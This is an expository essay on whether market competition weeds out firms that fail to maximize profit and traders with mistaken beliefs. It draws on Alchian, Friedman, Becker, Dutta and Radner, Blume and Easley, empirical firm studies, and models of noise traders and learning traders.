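A firm that chooses badly enough will run out of money because its income depends on how well it chooses, whereas a household can keep making inconsistent choices as long as its wages arrive. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that most economic models assume firms maximize profit with full knowledge of their technology and prices. Few managers know that much, but economists have defended this central assumption by applying the market selection hypothesis to firms: if competition removes those that fall short, the survivors can be treated as if they maximized profit with full knowledge.

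An owner can have coherent preferences without maximizing profit. A restaurant owner might, for example, prefer earning $60,000 and closing on Sundays to earning $70,000 and opening all week. If competition left only profit maximizers, it would remove this owner along with the incoherent ones. Incoherent owners may also survive if owners like this one do, but showing this would need separate evidence.

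### Positive profit or maximum profit?

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that "maximize profit" is useless as an instruction when the future is uncertain. A manager may have to choose between a plan with a higher average profit and one with less risk of a loss, without knowing which will earn more. But to survive, a firm needs only a positive profit, which means doing better than its actual competitors rather than matching an ideal one. Alchian compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs.

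Survival does not require foresight either. Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still driving. They were lucky, though an observer might credit them with good planning.

A long record of success doesn't prove skill either. In an example Alchian took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years, if their heirs took over, about a dozen. So we can't tell whether a hundred-year-old company survived through skill unless we know how many companies started with it and what risks they took.

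Real managers do try to make money, and Alchian thought they often do so by copying firms that have succeeded. He explained conventional markups and standard accounting ratios this way. Some managers copy badly and hit on something better by accident. Others experiment, but he doubted that trial and error would lead them to the best policy. They may have to accept lower profits before they can reach the highest ones, just as a nearsighted grasshopper that has climbed one rock in a mound may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. And when conditions keep changing, a manager can't tell whether profits rose because of an experiment or in spite of it.

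In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman made the bolder claim that firms behave as if they were rationally seeking the highest expected returns, because otherwise they would be unlikely to stay in business for long. He compared them to an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he had solved the equations for the paths of the balls, because otherwise he would not be an expert. A manager may follow habit or chance, but the firm will prosper and expand if the result happens to be consistent with maximizing returns. Otherwise, it will tend to lose resources unless someone outside supplies more.

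Suppose three bakeries can make a loaf for $2.50, $2.30 and $2.20, and an untried method would cost $2.00. If the price falls to $2.25, only the third bakery still makes a profit. Alchian's argument implies that it will survive even though its costs are 10% above the minimum. Friedman's conclusion follows only if some bakery tries the $2.00 method and then expands until the price is too low for the others. Alchian warned against assuming this, because success goes to the best of the actions actually tried, which may not include the best possible one.

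The two arguments agree about the direction of change. Suppose wages rise and every manager tells an interviewer that he won't adjust his workforce. Alchian pointed out that firms with fewer workers for their equipment now have relatively low costs and a better chance of surviving. The average firm will therefore use less labor, even if no individual firm changes. An economist can predict this without assuming that anyone has found the best mix of workers and machines. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) recounts how evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximization each claim Alchian's article for their side. Perhaps they can do so because the article supports both readings.

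### Orderly markets with irrational people

The economist Gary Becker showed in a 1962 article that some of the order in markets doesn't require selection. *Conducta irracional y teoría económica*, a Spanish translation of the article, begins with households that choose at random. Suppose each household has $100 to spend on apples and bread, which cost $1 each, and is equally likely to pick any combination that uses up the money. On average, households will buy 50 apples and 50 loaves. Now the price of apples doubles, and each household gets an extra $50 so that it can still afford the old average basket. It can now buy at most 75 apples or 150 loaves. Households that still choose at random will buy an average of 37.5 apples and 75 loaves. They buy a quarter fewer apples because apples are more expensive, even though no household considers the price when choosing.

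Becker also considered households that repeat their last purchase whenever they can. After the same price change, a household that used to buy 30 apples and 70 loaves can still afford the same purchase, but one that bought 80 apples and 20 loaves now needs $180 and has $150. Only the households that bought the most apples have to change, so total purchases of apples will probably fall. In both cases market demand follows the law of demand, which says that people buy less of a good when its price rises.

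In *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, Peck (2006) restates the result that, with two goods, the average purchases of random choosers satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, a consistency test that compares baskets in pairs. So a market's total purchases can look like those of one consistent shopper even when no shopper is consistent. Evidence that markets respond sensibly to prices therefore can't show that competition has removed people who choose badly.

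An orderly market may still serve people poorly, since someone who loves apples but chooses at random will often go home with bread. In *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013) use Friedman's standard of judging a theory by its predictions against the usual case for markets. If irrational buyers produce the same demand curve as rational ones, the assumption of rationality adds nothing to that prediction and economists can drop it. But they then lose the argument that voluntary trade makes the best use of what people have, because that argument depends on people accepting only trades that benefit them.

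The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had explained how people respond to prices but not where the prices come from. Kirzner thought prices move towards the right level because people whose plans fail make better ones. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer reply with a 1993 experiment in which Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. As long as the programs were held to a budget constraint, prices came close to the theoretical equilibrium after a few rounds, much as they did with human traders. The rules of the auction produced the adjustment that Kirzner attributed to people revising their plans.

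Becker applied the same reasoning to firms. He thought it was easy to construct counterexamples to the claim that survivors must act like profit maximizers. In his view, Alchian had instead shown that an irrational firm faces a budget constraint, just as a household does. The firm's budget is the largest profit it could have made, so a factory that could earn $1 million a year can waste up to $1 million on bad decisions or the owner's whims without making a loss. Competition shrinks this budget by reducing the profit that even a well-run firm can make. A monopolist can waste a lot, and so can an organization with income from elsewhere, such as a charity or a government agency.

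### What selection requires

The economist Edith Penrose criticized the biological analogy in 1952, arguing that firms have nothing like genes and that the people who run them, unlike animals under natural selection, make deliberate decisions. Tjalling Koopmans added in 1957 that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximization, economists should model the selection to find out when it leads to maximization.

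In the 1960s, Sidney Winter examined the conditions under which competition selects for firms that maximize profit. A firm's success must come from a routine that it will repeat. If a store picks the best price by chance this year and another price at random next year, its growth won't make the best price more common. Conditions must also stay the same for long enough. In Alchian's example, if someone moves the gas stations to another road every few days, the surviving travelers won't collect on any one road. Finally, profitable firms have to grow. A family bakery with the lowest costs in town puts no pressure on its rivals if the family is happy with one shop.

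When these conditions hold, selection can work as Friedman expected. Winter and Richard Nelson later built a model in which firms reinvest their earnings, prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. Profit maximizers grow fastest and eventually dominate. *Optimality and natural selection in markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) uses a richer model and also finds that selection favors profit-maximizing firms. But the market's long-run behavior still differs from that in models that assume all firms maximize, so the selection process can affect the market even if maximizers win.

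Maximizers have less of an advantage when firms are large enough to affect the price. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm may then improve its relative position by spite, which means giving up some profit to reduce its rivals' profits by more. For example, two firms with no production costs might sell in a market where the price in dollars is 12 minus the total number of units sold. If each sells 4 units, the price is $4 and each earns $16, the most it can get given what the other is doing. If one firm raises its output to 5, the price falls to $3, and that firm earns $15 while its rival earns $12. By failing to maximize, the spiteful firm has lost $1 but moved $3 ahead of its rival. If survival depends on doing better than competitors, as Alchian supposed, the spiteful firm is more likely to last.

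### Firms that last by paying out less

In Dutta and Radner's model (*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, 1999), a profit-maximizing firm is certain to go bankrupt eventually, while some firms that do not maximize profit have a chance of lasting forever.

The result depends on the distinction between what a firm earns and what it pays out. If profit meant earnings, the way to maximize it would be never to pay the owners anything, since a firm that keeps all its money lasts longest and therefore earns for longest. The owners would get no return at all. Dutta and Radner therefore define profit as the expected value of all future payouts, discounted at the interest rate r:

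profit = E ∫ e^(−rt) dW(t)

Here W(t) is the total the firm has paid out by time t. Earnings vary randomly around an average, and the firm fails if its capital falls to zero.

A dollar that stays in the firm helps protect it against a run of losses, but the owners have to wait for that dollar. The more capital the firm has, the less protection another dollar adds. Above some level, which Dutta and Radner call b\*, the added protection is no longer worth the wait. A profit-maximizing firm pays out nothing while its capital is below b\* and immediately pays out anything above it. Since its capital never exceeds b\*, a long enough run of losses will eventually use it all up.

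A firm that pays out less than it earns on average can escape this fate because its reserve tends to grow. If it earns m a year on average with variance s, pays out w a year and starts with capital y, the probability that it never fails is

1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s)

provided that m is greater than w. If it pays out all its average earnings or more, the probability is zero.

If a firm earns an average of $1 million a year, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and the interest rate is 5%, Dutta and Radner's formulas imply that it maximizes profit by keeping a reserve of at most $8.4 million. A firm that starts with that amount but pays out a steady $500,000 a year has an 88% chance of never failing. If it instead maximizes profit, it will certainly fail, though after about 120 years on average. At an interest rate of 10%, the owners are less willing to wait for their money, so the profit-maximizing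 reserve falls to $5.7 million. A firm that starts with this reserve and maximizes profit lasts 28 years on average.

The doomed firm makes its owners richer than the cautious firm would. Discounted at 5%, its future payouts are worth $20 million to them at the start, while the cautious firm's are worth at most $10 million. Yet after a few centuries, probably only the cautious firm would still exist. A firm's disappearance is therefore poor evidence that its owners chose badly.

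Dutta and Radner argue that a cautious firm can still attract investors, because the best projects can return more than investors could get elsewhere. An entrepreneur with such a project can promise investors the going rate and use the surplus to build up a reserve. Competition for funds forces everyone to maximize profit only if there are enough equally good projects to absorb all the available money. If copying the best firms takes even a short time, some cautious entrepreneurs will get funding. As new firms enter each year, the cautious firms that never fail accumulate while the profit maximizers keep failing, so the maximizers' share of all firms tends to zero.

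That is a share of the number of firms, and we can infer little from it about which firms do most of the business. Dutta and Radner mention another model, by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram, in which cautious firms come to dominate in number while a few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth. Takeovers could also shorten the cautious firm's life, since its cash would attract buyers. Dutta and Radner accept that the threat of a takeover may limit how much cash managers hoard, though the expense of a takeover battle would protect some managers.

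The model also doesn't show that incoherent managers survive, because a manager whose main aim is to keep the firm alive can pursue that aim coherently. Dutta and Radner contrast their approach with Nelson and Winter's, in which firms follow fixed rules because maximizing profit is too hard to calculate. To learn how such firms fare, we have to look at real ones.

### Which firms close, and which stay open?

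Factories that close tend to be less productive than those that stay open, but researchers usually measure productivity by revenue, which makes a factory with high prices look efficient. In 2008 Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson avoided this problem by studying US factories that made simple products, such as concrete, bread and plywood, for which census records gave both quantities and prices. Efficient factories and those that faced strong demand were both more likely to survive, but demand made the larger difference. Efficient factories also tended to charge less, so revenue figures had understated their advantage.

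A firm's survival depends on profitability, as Alchian said, and a factory can be profitable without being efficient. For example, a badly run concrete plant may stay open because it is the only one near a building site. In Becker's terms, its location gives it a profit that it can afford to waste.

Syverson's other work shows how much inefficiency can persist. In a typical narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th percentile. Part of this gap may reflect better machines or more skilled workers that the data miss, so it doesn't directly measure bad management. But Syverson also found that competition narrows the gap. Where construction was dense and builders could easily switch between suppliers of ready-mixed concrete, productivity was higher on average and varied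 less between plants. We would expect this pattern if inefficient plants find it harder to survive when customers can go elsewhere.

The best evidence that firms fail to maximize profit comes from an experiment on large textile firms near Mumbai, which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published in 2013. They gave some factories free help from a consulting firm to introduce standard practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines and tracking stock. Compared with a control group, these factories raised productivity by 17% in the first year, and the researchers estimated that annual profit rose by about $300,000 per factory. Within three years, the firms that received help were opening more factories. Because the researchers chose at random which factories to help, we can be fairly confident that the old practices had been holding profits down.

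The owners had not adopted the practices earlier mainly because they didn't know about them or didn't believe they would pay. The firms had survived competition because better-run rivals weren't expanding at their expense, so Winter's condition about growth did not hold in practice. Owners were reluctant to let anyone outside the family run a factory, so the time relatives could spare limited a firm's growth.

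When the researchers went back nine years after the experiment, they found that few of the practices had spread between firms, although many had spread between factories of the same firm. The original factories had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors were short of time, but they were still well ahead of the control group. Alchian expected managers to copy what works, but in this industry they apparently either couldn't see what their competitors were doing or didn't recognize its value.

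### Mistakes in pricing, bidding and entry

Large firms in rich countries also make choices that seem to cost them money. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow reported in 2019 that most US food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, even though incomes and local competition vary widely. They estimated from how sales responded to prices that the median chain gave up $16 million a year in profit by not adjusting prices to each store's customers. The chains' average prices, however, were broadly in line with what would maximize profit.

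People in the industry cited managerial inertia as a reason for uniform pricing, but also a worry that customers would resent paying more than shoppers across town. If that worry is justified, the true loss is smaller than $16 million, and uniform pricing may not be a mistake. Even if it is a mistake, almost every chain makes it. As with the runners in Alchian's example, none falls behind the others, so the pressure to change is weak as long as no chain improves.

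The mistakes are easier to identify in electricity markets, where researchers can estimate each power station's production costs. In 2008 Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller compared the bids of Texas generating firms with the bids that would have earned them the most. The largest seller came close to the benchmark. Many small firms priced additional power so high that they sold too little of it and missed a large part of their potential profit. In a 2019 study with two colleagues, Hortaçsu and Puller described these departures from the benchmark as persistent, so repeated bidding had not been enough to correct them.

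The small firms stayed in business partly because most of the state's power was sold under advance contracts. This auction handled only the small remainder, so a firm could bid badly and still make money. Skilled bidding also requires a staff of traders, whose salaries a small firm might not recover from the extra profit, so crude bidding may be the sensible choice for such a firm. But it raises the cost of electricity, because more expensive power stations run in place of cheaper ones whose owners bid too high. The 2019 study estimated that the market could become significantly more efficient if more sophisticated firms took over the less sophisticated ones and handled their bidding.

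Bad decisions became rarer in the market for local telephone service, which the US government opened to competition in 1996. Avi Goldfarb and Mo Xiao reported in 2011 that more experienced and better-educated managers tended to enter towns with fewer competitors. In their model, managers differ in how well they anticipate what rivals will do. A manager who ignores rivals may enter an attractive town and find that several other firms have entered too. Goldfarb and Xiao did not estimate how much money this mistake cost firms, but their estimates of managers' ability helped to predict how well firms did later.

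Many of the new telephone companies later failed, and the estimated level of ability was higher after this shakeout. That fits the market selection hypothesis, since the firms that failed may have been those with the least able managers. The remaining managers may also have learned from seeing so many competitors fail. Either way, entering a crowded market puts a new company's whole investment at risk, whereas a supermarket chain can misprice its goods for years and remain profitable.

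## When do markets take wealth from traders with wrong beliefs?

In a financial market, a mistaken trader can lose wealth without anyone going out of business, because a bet that one side loses makes the other side richer. The economist Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that traders who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth, so their forecasts would count for more and prices would move closer to the true values. Economists have since proved a version of this. If traders are equally patient, can bet on every possible event and share a limited total of resources, those whose beliefs are less accurate than a rival's will end up with almost nothing. The proof assumes every trader is coherent, so it does not apply to incoherent traders.

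### The rule that grows fastest

Correct beliefs do not guarantee that a trader's wealth will grow. Blume (2011), in *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets*, describes a gambler who can bet any part of her money once a day for 50 days. Each day she has a 2/3 chance of winning as much as she stakes and a 1/3 chance of losing the stake. To maximize her expected wealth, she has to bet everything every day. On average she will finish with 1.8 million times her starting money, but she will finish with nothing unless she wins all 50 bets, which has a probability of less than two in a billion.

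If she instead bets a fixed fraction f of her money each day, its long-run growth rate is

2/3 × log(1 + f) + 1/3 × log(1 − f)

(All logarithms here are natural.) The rate is highest when f is 1/3, and she will then typically finish with about 17 times her starting wealth. Economists call choosing f this way the Kelly rule, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly. It maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, so it suits someone whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth. The woman who bets everything is equally coherent, but her utility rises in proportion to her wealth.

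In 1992 Blume and Easley applied this reasoning to a market in which the traders' own bets set the odds. Each trader has a savings rule, which determines how much wealth to keep invested, and a portfolio rule, which divides that investment among claims on different events. As they explain in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), if one trader's rules give the highest expected growth in wealth share, that trader eventually owns everything. A trader can get the highest expected growth by saving at the highest rate in the market and dividing the savings among the claims in proportion to the events' true probabilities.

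A trader with log utility who knows those probabilities will choose this portfolio. Suppose she puts a fraction a of her savings on an event with probability q, and a claim that pays $1 if the event happens costs p. Her savings are then multiplied by a/p if it happens. She therefore maximizes the sum of q × log(a/p) over all events, which equals the sum of q × log(a) minus the sum of q × log(p). She can't affect the second sum, and the first is largest when each a equals q, so she divides her savings according to her beliefs whatever the prices are.

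Other coherent traders may do badly even if they know the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but nearly all the money in the market belongs to people who always put 55% of their savings on heads and the other 45% on tails. A claim that pays $1 on heads will cost about $0.55, and one on tails about $0.45. A newcomer who knows that the coin is fair, and who cares only about expected wealth, will put everything on tails for an expected return of about 11%. She will lose it all the first time the coin lands heads. The others are wrong about the coin, but they stay in the market because they always have some money on each side.

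Blume and Easley showed more generally that a rational portfolio rule can lose to one that no rational trader would use, even if both traders save at the same rate. Sandroni (2000) notes in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that if nobody follows the log rule, the traders who predict best may not prosper most.

### Why the less accurate trader vanishes

Sandroni obtained a result more favorable to accurate traders by letting all traders choose how much to save. In his model, wealth consists of assets with uncertain dividends. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended the result to a wide class of economies with complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future event.

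The traders in these economies live forever and consume a single good, whose total amount stays between a fixed minimum above zero and a fixed maximum. Each trader maximizes expected discounted utility, with a discount factor β between 0 and 1 that gives the weight on next period's utility relative to this period's. More patient traders have a higher β. Each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before, and the utility added per unit grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. So no trader will risk ending up with nothing, which rules out traders like the newcomer who put everything on tails.

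Let h be one possible history of events up to date t, and π(h) the price, at the start, of a unit of consumption to be delivered if h occurs. A trader who has spent her budget as well as possible can't gain by moving a dollar from one of these claims to another. The last dollar she spends on each claim must therefore add the same expected utility. For trader i this means

βᵢᵗ × Pᵢ(h) × uᵢ′(cᵢ) = mᵢ × π(h)

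where Pᵢ(h) is the probability the trader gave to the history, uᵢ′(cᵢ) is the utility of a little more consumption if it occurs, and mᵢ is a constant. Call two of the traders Anna and Ben. If we divide Anna's equation by Ben's, the price cancels:

u_A′(c_A) / u_B′(c_B) = k × (β_B/β_A)ᵗ × P_B(h)/P_A(h)

Here k is another constant. Anna's consumption relative to Ben's depends on how patient each of them is and how probable each thought the events that actually happened. If Ben gave those events a higher probability, he bought more consumption in case they happened.

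Now suppose that each period's event is independent of the others, and that event s has a true probability of q(s) while trader i believes it to be pᵢ(s). Over a long time, s will happen in a fraction q(s) of periods. Taking the logarithm of the last equation and dividing by t therefore gives a number that settles down to Ben's *survival index* minus Anna's. Trader i's survival index is

log βᵢ − Iᵢ, where Iᵢ = Σ q(s) × log(q(s)/pᵢ(s))

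The quantity Iᵢ is the *relative entropy* of the true probabilities with respect to the trader's beliefs. It is zero if the beliefs are correct and positive if they are not.

If Ben has the higher index, the left side of the equation grows without limit. Either the value to Anna of a little more consumption becomes infinite, or its value to Ben falls to zero. Its value to Ben could fall to zero only if he consumed an unlimited amount, which is impossible because the total has a maximum. So Anna's consumption tends to zero. By the same argument, any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. The index doesn't include the utility function, so among these traders, attitudes to risk don't affect who vanishes.

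Blume and Easley's earlier encyclopedia entry on market selection gives a more intuitive argument for equally patient traders. Suppose Anna believes the coin is fair and Ben believes it lands heads 60% of the time. Over an endless series of tosses, Anna is certain that half will be heads, and Ben is certain that 60% will be. Each would trade away all consumption in the cases the other expects, because those cases seem impossible. A complete market lets them do so, and whoever is wrong has sold all their consumption in the case that occurs.

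### A fair coin

Suppose the coin is fair, so Anna is right, and both traders have log utility and the same patience. Each has $100 to invest in the next toss and splits it between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they assign. The $200 goes to those who bet on the correct outcome, in proportion to their stakes on it.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Stake on heads | $50 | $60 |
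| Stake on tails | $50 | $40 |
| Wealth after heads | $90.91 | $109.09 |
| Wealth after tails | $111.11 | $88.89 |

Heads multiplies Ben's wealth relative to Anna's by 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.8. A head and a tail together multiply it by 0.96, a 4% loss. The survival index gives the same answer. Ben's relative entropy is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4), or 0.0204. The logarithm of his consumption relative to Anna's falls by that much per toss on average, so his relative consumption halves about every 34 tosses.

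Ben may still gain on Anna through luck, but the chance that he has done so falls from 14% after 100 tosses to less than one in a thousand after 1,000. Smaller errors take much longer to have much effect. Ben's relative consumption would halve every 138 tosses if he believed the probability was 0.55, and about every 3,500 if he believed it was 0.51. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) finds more generally that halving the error roughly quadruples the time for which a mistaken trader can keep a large share of the market against a well-informed one.

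Prices become more accurate as Ben loses wealth. A claim on heads costs $0.55 at the start, the average of the two beliefs weighted by wealth. If the first toss is heads, Ben owns 54.5% of the wealth and the price rises to $0.5545. Someone who initially thought Anna and Ben were equally likely to be right about the coin, and then applied Bayes' rule, would now also put the probability of heads at 0.5545. Blume and Easley point out that the two numbers match after every toss. The price therefore changes as a Bayesian's estimate would, even though Anna and Ben never change their minds. But it can only settle at a probability that some trader believes. If the only traders were Ben and someone who believed 0.7, the price would settle at $0.60.

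Differences in patience can reverse the result. Suppose Anna's discount factor is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.97. With log utility, Anna consumes 5% of her wealth each period and Ben consumes 3%. Her index is log 0.95, or −0.0513. His is log 0.97 minus 0.0204 for his wrong beliefs, or −0.0509. Because Ben's index is higher, Anna's share of wealth falls toward zero even though her beliefs are correct. The price of a claim on heads converges to $0.60 and remains wrong.

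This would take an extremely long time. The indexes differ by only 0.0004, so Anna's relative consumption halves about every 1,640 periods on average. Random variation in the coin flips would typically outweigh that trend for the first 230,000 periods. The theorem is about who remains in the limit, which may have no bearing on what happens in anyone's lifetime. Anna also hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since she preferred to consume more early on and did so.

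Another unrealistic feature of these economies is that traders can sell nearly all of their future income. Everyone receives some of the good in every period, so a trader's consumption can tend to zero only if they have made such a sale. Few workers can sell their wages for the next 40 years, so the theorem does not apply to most households. *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) lists incomplete markets and rapid growth in total consumption among the conditions in which the hypothesis can fail. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) adds to that list.

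### When traders are equally good

Suppose Anna leaves, and Ben's only rival is Carl, who is just as patient and believes that the coin lands heads 40% of the time. Both are wrong by the same amount, so they have the same survival index. Each head multiplies the ratio of Ben's wealth to Carl's by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. If they start with equal wealth, ten more heads than tails will leave Ben with about 58 times as much as Carl. An excess of ten heads is ordinary after 100 tosses.

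Given enough time, a fair coin will produce an excess of heads as large as we like, and later an equally large excess of tails. Ben and Carl therefore take turns owning almost everything, and neither vanishes. The price of a claim on heads swings between about $0.40 and $0.60. The average of their beliefs is exactly right, but the price equals that average only when they are equally rich. If Anna came back with the same patience as Ben and Carl, they would both vanish.

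A crowd can judge better than its best member because opposite errors cancel out. In standard selection models, the market loses this advantage because the most accurate trader eventually holds almost all the wealth, and the other traders' beliefs stop affecting prices. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* finds conditions under which prices can keep the advantage if some traders adjust their beliefs towards the market's.

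A trader may share the highest index and still vanish. Blume and Easley raised this possibility in a 2006 draft, *The Market Organism*, and explain it in their 2008 survey. It can happen to a trader who is more accurate than her rivals but less patient, so that all their indexes are equal, and whose beliefs lie between theirs. She does relatively well when the number of times each event has happened is close to what the true probabilities imply. With two or three possible events, the counts keep returning to those values, but with four or more they eventually drift away for good, and some rival with more extreme beliefs is always ahead of her. Prices may then be approximately right for only a limited time, even if her beliefs are exactly correct.

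### Traders who learn

Anna and Ben never change their minds, but real traders can learn from results. Suppose Dora has log utility and the same patience as Anna, starts out thinking the coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 60% of the time, and updates by Bayes' rule. She then gives any series of tosses a probability that is the average of Anna's and Ben's, so it is always at least half of Anna's. By the equation for relative consumption, Dora's consumption relative to Anna's can never fall below half its starting value, so she survives even though Anna knew the truth from the start.

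Emil starts out considering every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. He too will learn that the coin is fair, but his consumption still shrinks toward zero. The table gives the ratio of Emil's consumption to Anna's, and of Ben's to Anna's, each as a share of its starting value, if exactly half the tosses are heads.

| Tosses | Emil, who learns | Ben, who always believes 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
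| 100 | 12% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 4% | about 0.0000001% |

In the first 100 tosses, Emil loses about as much by learning from scratch as Ben does by being wrong. After that, Emil does far better than Ben, but he never knows quite as much as Anna, and his relative consumption keeps falling roughly in proportion to 1/√t.

According to a theorem in Blume's lectures, among equally patient Bayesians who all learn the truth, those who have to estimate more unknown numbers end up with almost none of the wealth. For example, someone who knows nothing about a die has to estimate five probabilities, since the sixth follows from the rest. A rival who correctly assumes that opposite faces are equally likely has to estimate only two, and will eventually own almost everything.

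Assuming too much is worse if the assumption is false. A Bayesian who considers only 0.6 and 0.7 as possible probabilities for the fair coin will become certain of 0.6 and end up like Ben. Easley and colleagues compared such Bayesians with *no-regret learners*, a type of computer science algorithm. A trader's regret is the log wealth that the best fixed portfolio, chosen in hindsight, would have produced, minus the trader's own log wealth. A no-regret learner adjusts its portfolio after each result so that its regret per period tends to zero, and it doesn't need a list of theories that includes the true one. One well-known algorithm of this kind makes the same investments as Emil.

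A trader provably survives only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some fixed amount. A Bayesian with a short list of theories that includes the truth meets this condition and drives out no-regret learners whose regret keeps growing, however slowly. If the list leaves out the truth, the Bayesian's regret grows in proportion to time, and any no-regret learner drives it out. Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani (2023) also discuss cases where a Bayesian loses to other traders.

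Bayesians have trouble with change as well. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, Dora will favor the theory that it is fair over the theory that it lands heads 60% of the time by around 700 million to one. If somebody then swaps it for a coin that does land heads 60% of the time, she will need about another 1,000 tosses before she considers the two theories equally likely again. Easley and colleagues propose adding a small extra weight to every theory after each update, so that none becomes too improbable to recover. The extra weight shrinks as 1/t², and if the coin never changes, the trader's regret is very likely to stay below a fixed limit.

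### Accuracy without coherence

This doesn't show that markets remove incoherent traders, because the theorem compares coherent traders with each other. Ben's probabilities add up to 1 and he maximizes expected utility, so nobody could make a Dutch book against him. Anna profits from his mistake without trying to exploit him. She bets her beliefs whatever the price and doesn't need to know that he exists. Ben can also win because he is more patient, without anyone exploiting Anna.

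Coherence also does very little to make a trader accurate. Blume and Easley prove that any rule for turning past observations into probabilities for the next one is consistent with some coherent set of beliefs. For example, a gambler can coherently be 90% sure of tails after every head and 90% sure of heads after every tail. If the coin is fair, he falls behind Anna 25 times as fast as Ben does.

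Someone with incoherent beliefs may do better than either man. Suppose a trader gives heads and tails a probability of 0.55 each and divides her savings in proportion to those probabilities. She puts half on each, as Anna does, and if she saves as much, her wealth grows at the same rate. A dealer could still sell her the two claims for $1.10 in a private trade, but in this market the pair costs $1. Blume and Easley (1992) compare rules by how fast wealth grows, whether or not the rules come from coherent preferences.

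Easley and colleagues come closer to testing inconsistency itself. They imagine a trader who has two theories, one of them true, and who gives each new observation slightly too much or too little weight, with equal probability. Her errors average out to zero, but any rival who converges on the truth drives her out, because her departures from Bayes' rule keep her beliefs from settling on it. A trader who uses Easley and colleagues' remedy for changing coins also departs from the rule at every step, but can survive.

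## How can mistaken or non-standard traders survive?

A mistaken trader can survive if the mistake leads him to take risks that pay well or to save more, or if he cannot place the bets that would ruin him. Some traders whose preferences violate expected utility theory even drive out expected utility maximizers with correct beliefs. These results are consistent with the theorem on complete markets because each drops at least one of the theorem's assumptions.

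### Taking more risk

Risky investments usually pay more on average, so a trader who underestimates a risk, and therefore takes more of it, may grow richer than one who judges it correctly. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) showed this with a model in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*. Noise traders act on beliefs that the available information does not support, and those in the model misjudge how much returns vary.

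Suppose a stock earns an average of 6% a year more than a savings account, with a standard deviation of 20%. If a trader keeps a fraction w of her wealth in the stock and the rest in the account, her wealth typically grows faster than the account by about

0.06w − 0.02w²

a year. The second term is the cost of volatility: after a 50% loss, it takes a 100% gain to get back to the start. Growth is fastest when w is 1.5, which is what the Kelly rule recommends and which means borrowing to invest. A trader who judges the stock correctly, but is three times as averse to risk as someone with log utility, will choose a w of 0.5 and gain 2.5% a year. A noise trader with the same attitude to risk, who thinks the variance is half its true size, will choose a w of 1 and gain 4%. If they start with equal wealth, there is an 86% chance that the noise trader will be richer after 50 years. But the error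 can also be too large. If he thought the variance was a sixth of its true size, he would choose a w of 3 and gain nothing.

Noise traders can get rich by taking risks they would refuse if they understood them. De Long and colleagues found that such traders can end up with a high share of wealth with probability close to one, even though they also consume more. But this result assumes that noise traders do not affect prices, which is hard to believe of people who own most of the market.

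*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) presents an earlier model in which noise traders do affect prices. Two assets pay the same fixed dividend forever. Anyone can buy or sell the first for $1, but the supply of the second is fixed, so its price depends on demand. Noise traders' opinions about the second asset's future price vary at random. Investors buy when young and have to sell to the next generation.

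Say the dividend is 5 cents a year and the price of the second asset averages $0.80. Even at this low price, rational investors buy only a limited amount, because the next generation of noise traders may be more pessimistic and pay even less. The second asset therefore keeps yielding about 6.25% a year, compared with 5% for the first. An investor who puts $80 of her $100 into the second asset and the rest into the first will earn about $6 a year, while one who puts in $40 will earn $5.50. The extra return compensates investors for a risk that exists only because of the noise traders.

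Noise traders who are bullish on average hold more of this asset, but they also push up its price and buy at bad times. In the model, their expected return exceeds that of rational investors by

b − (1 + r)²(b² + v) / (2gnv)

Here b is how much noise traders overestimate the next price on average, v is the variance of their opinions, n is their share of all investors, r is the dividend, and g measures everyone's aversion to risk. The first b is the gain from holding more of the asset. The b² reflects the higher price that their demand creates. The v next to it reflects the loss from bad timing, since noise traders buy most when others like them are buying too. The v in the denominator helps them because rational investors bet less against noise traders whose opinions vary more. The whole expression is negative if b is zero, negative, or very large, so only moderately bullish noise traders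 can earn more.

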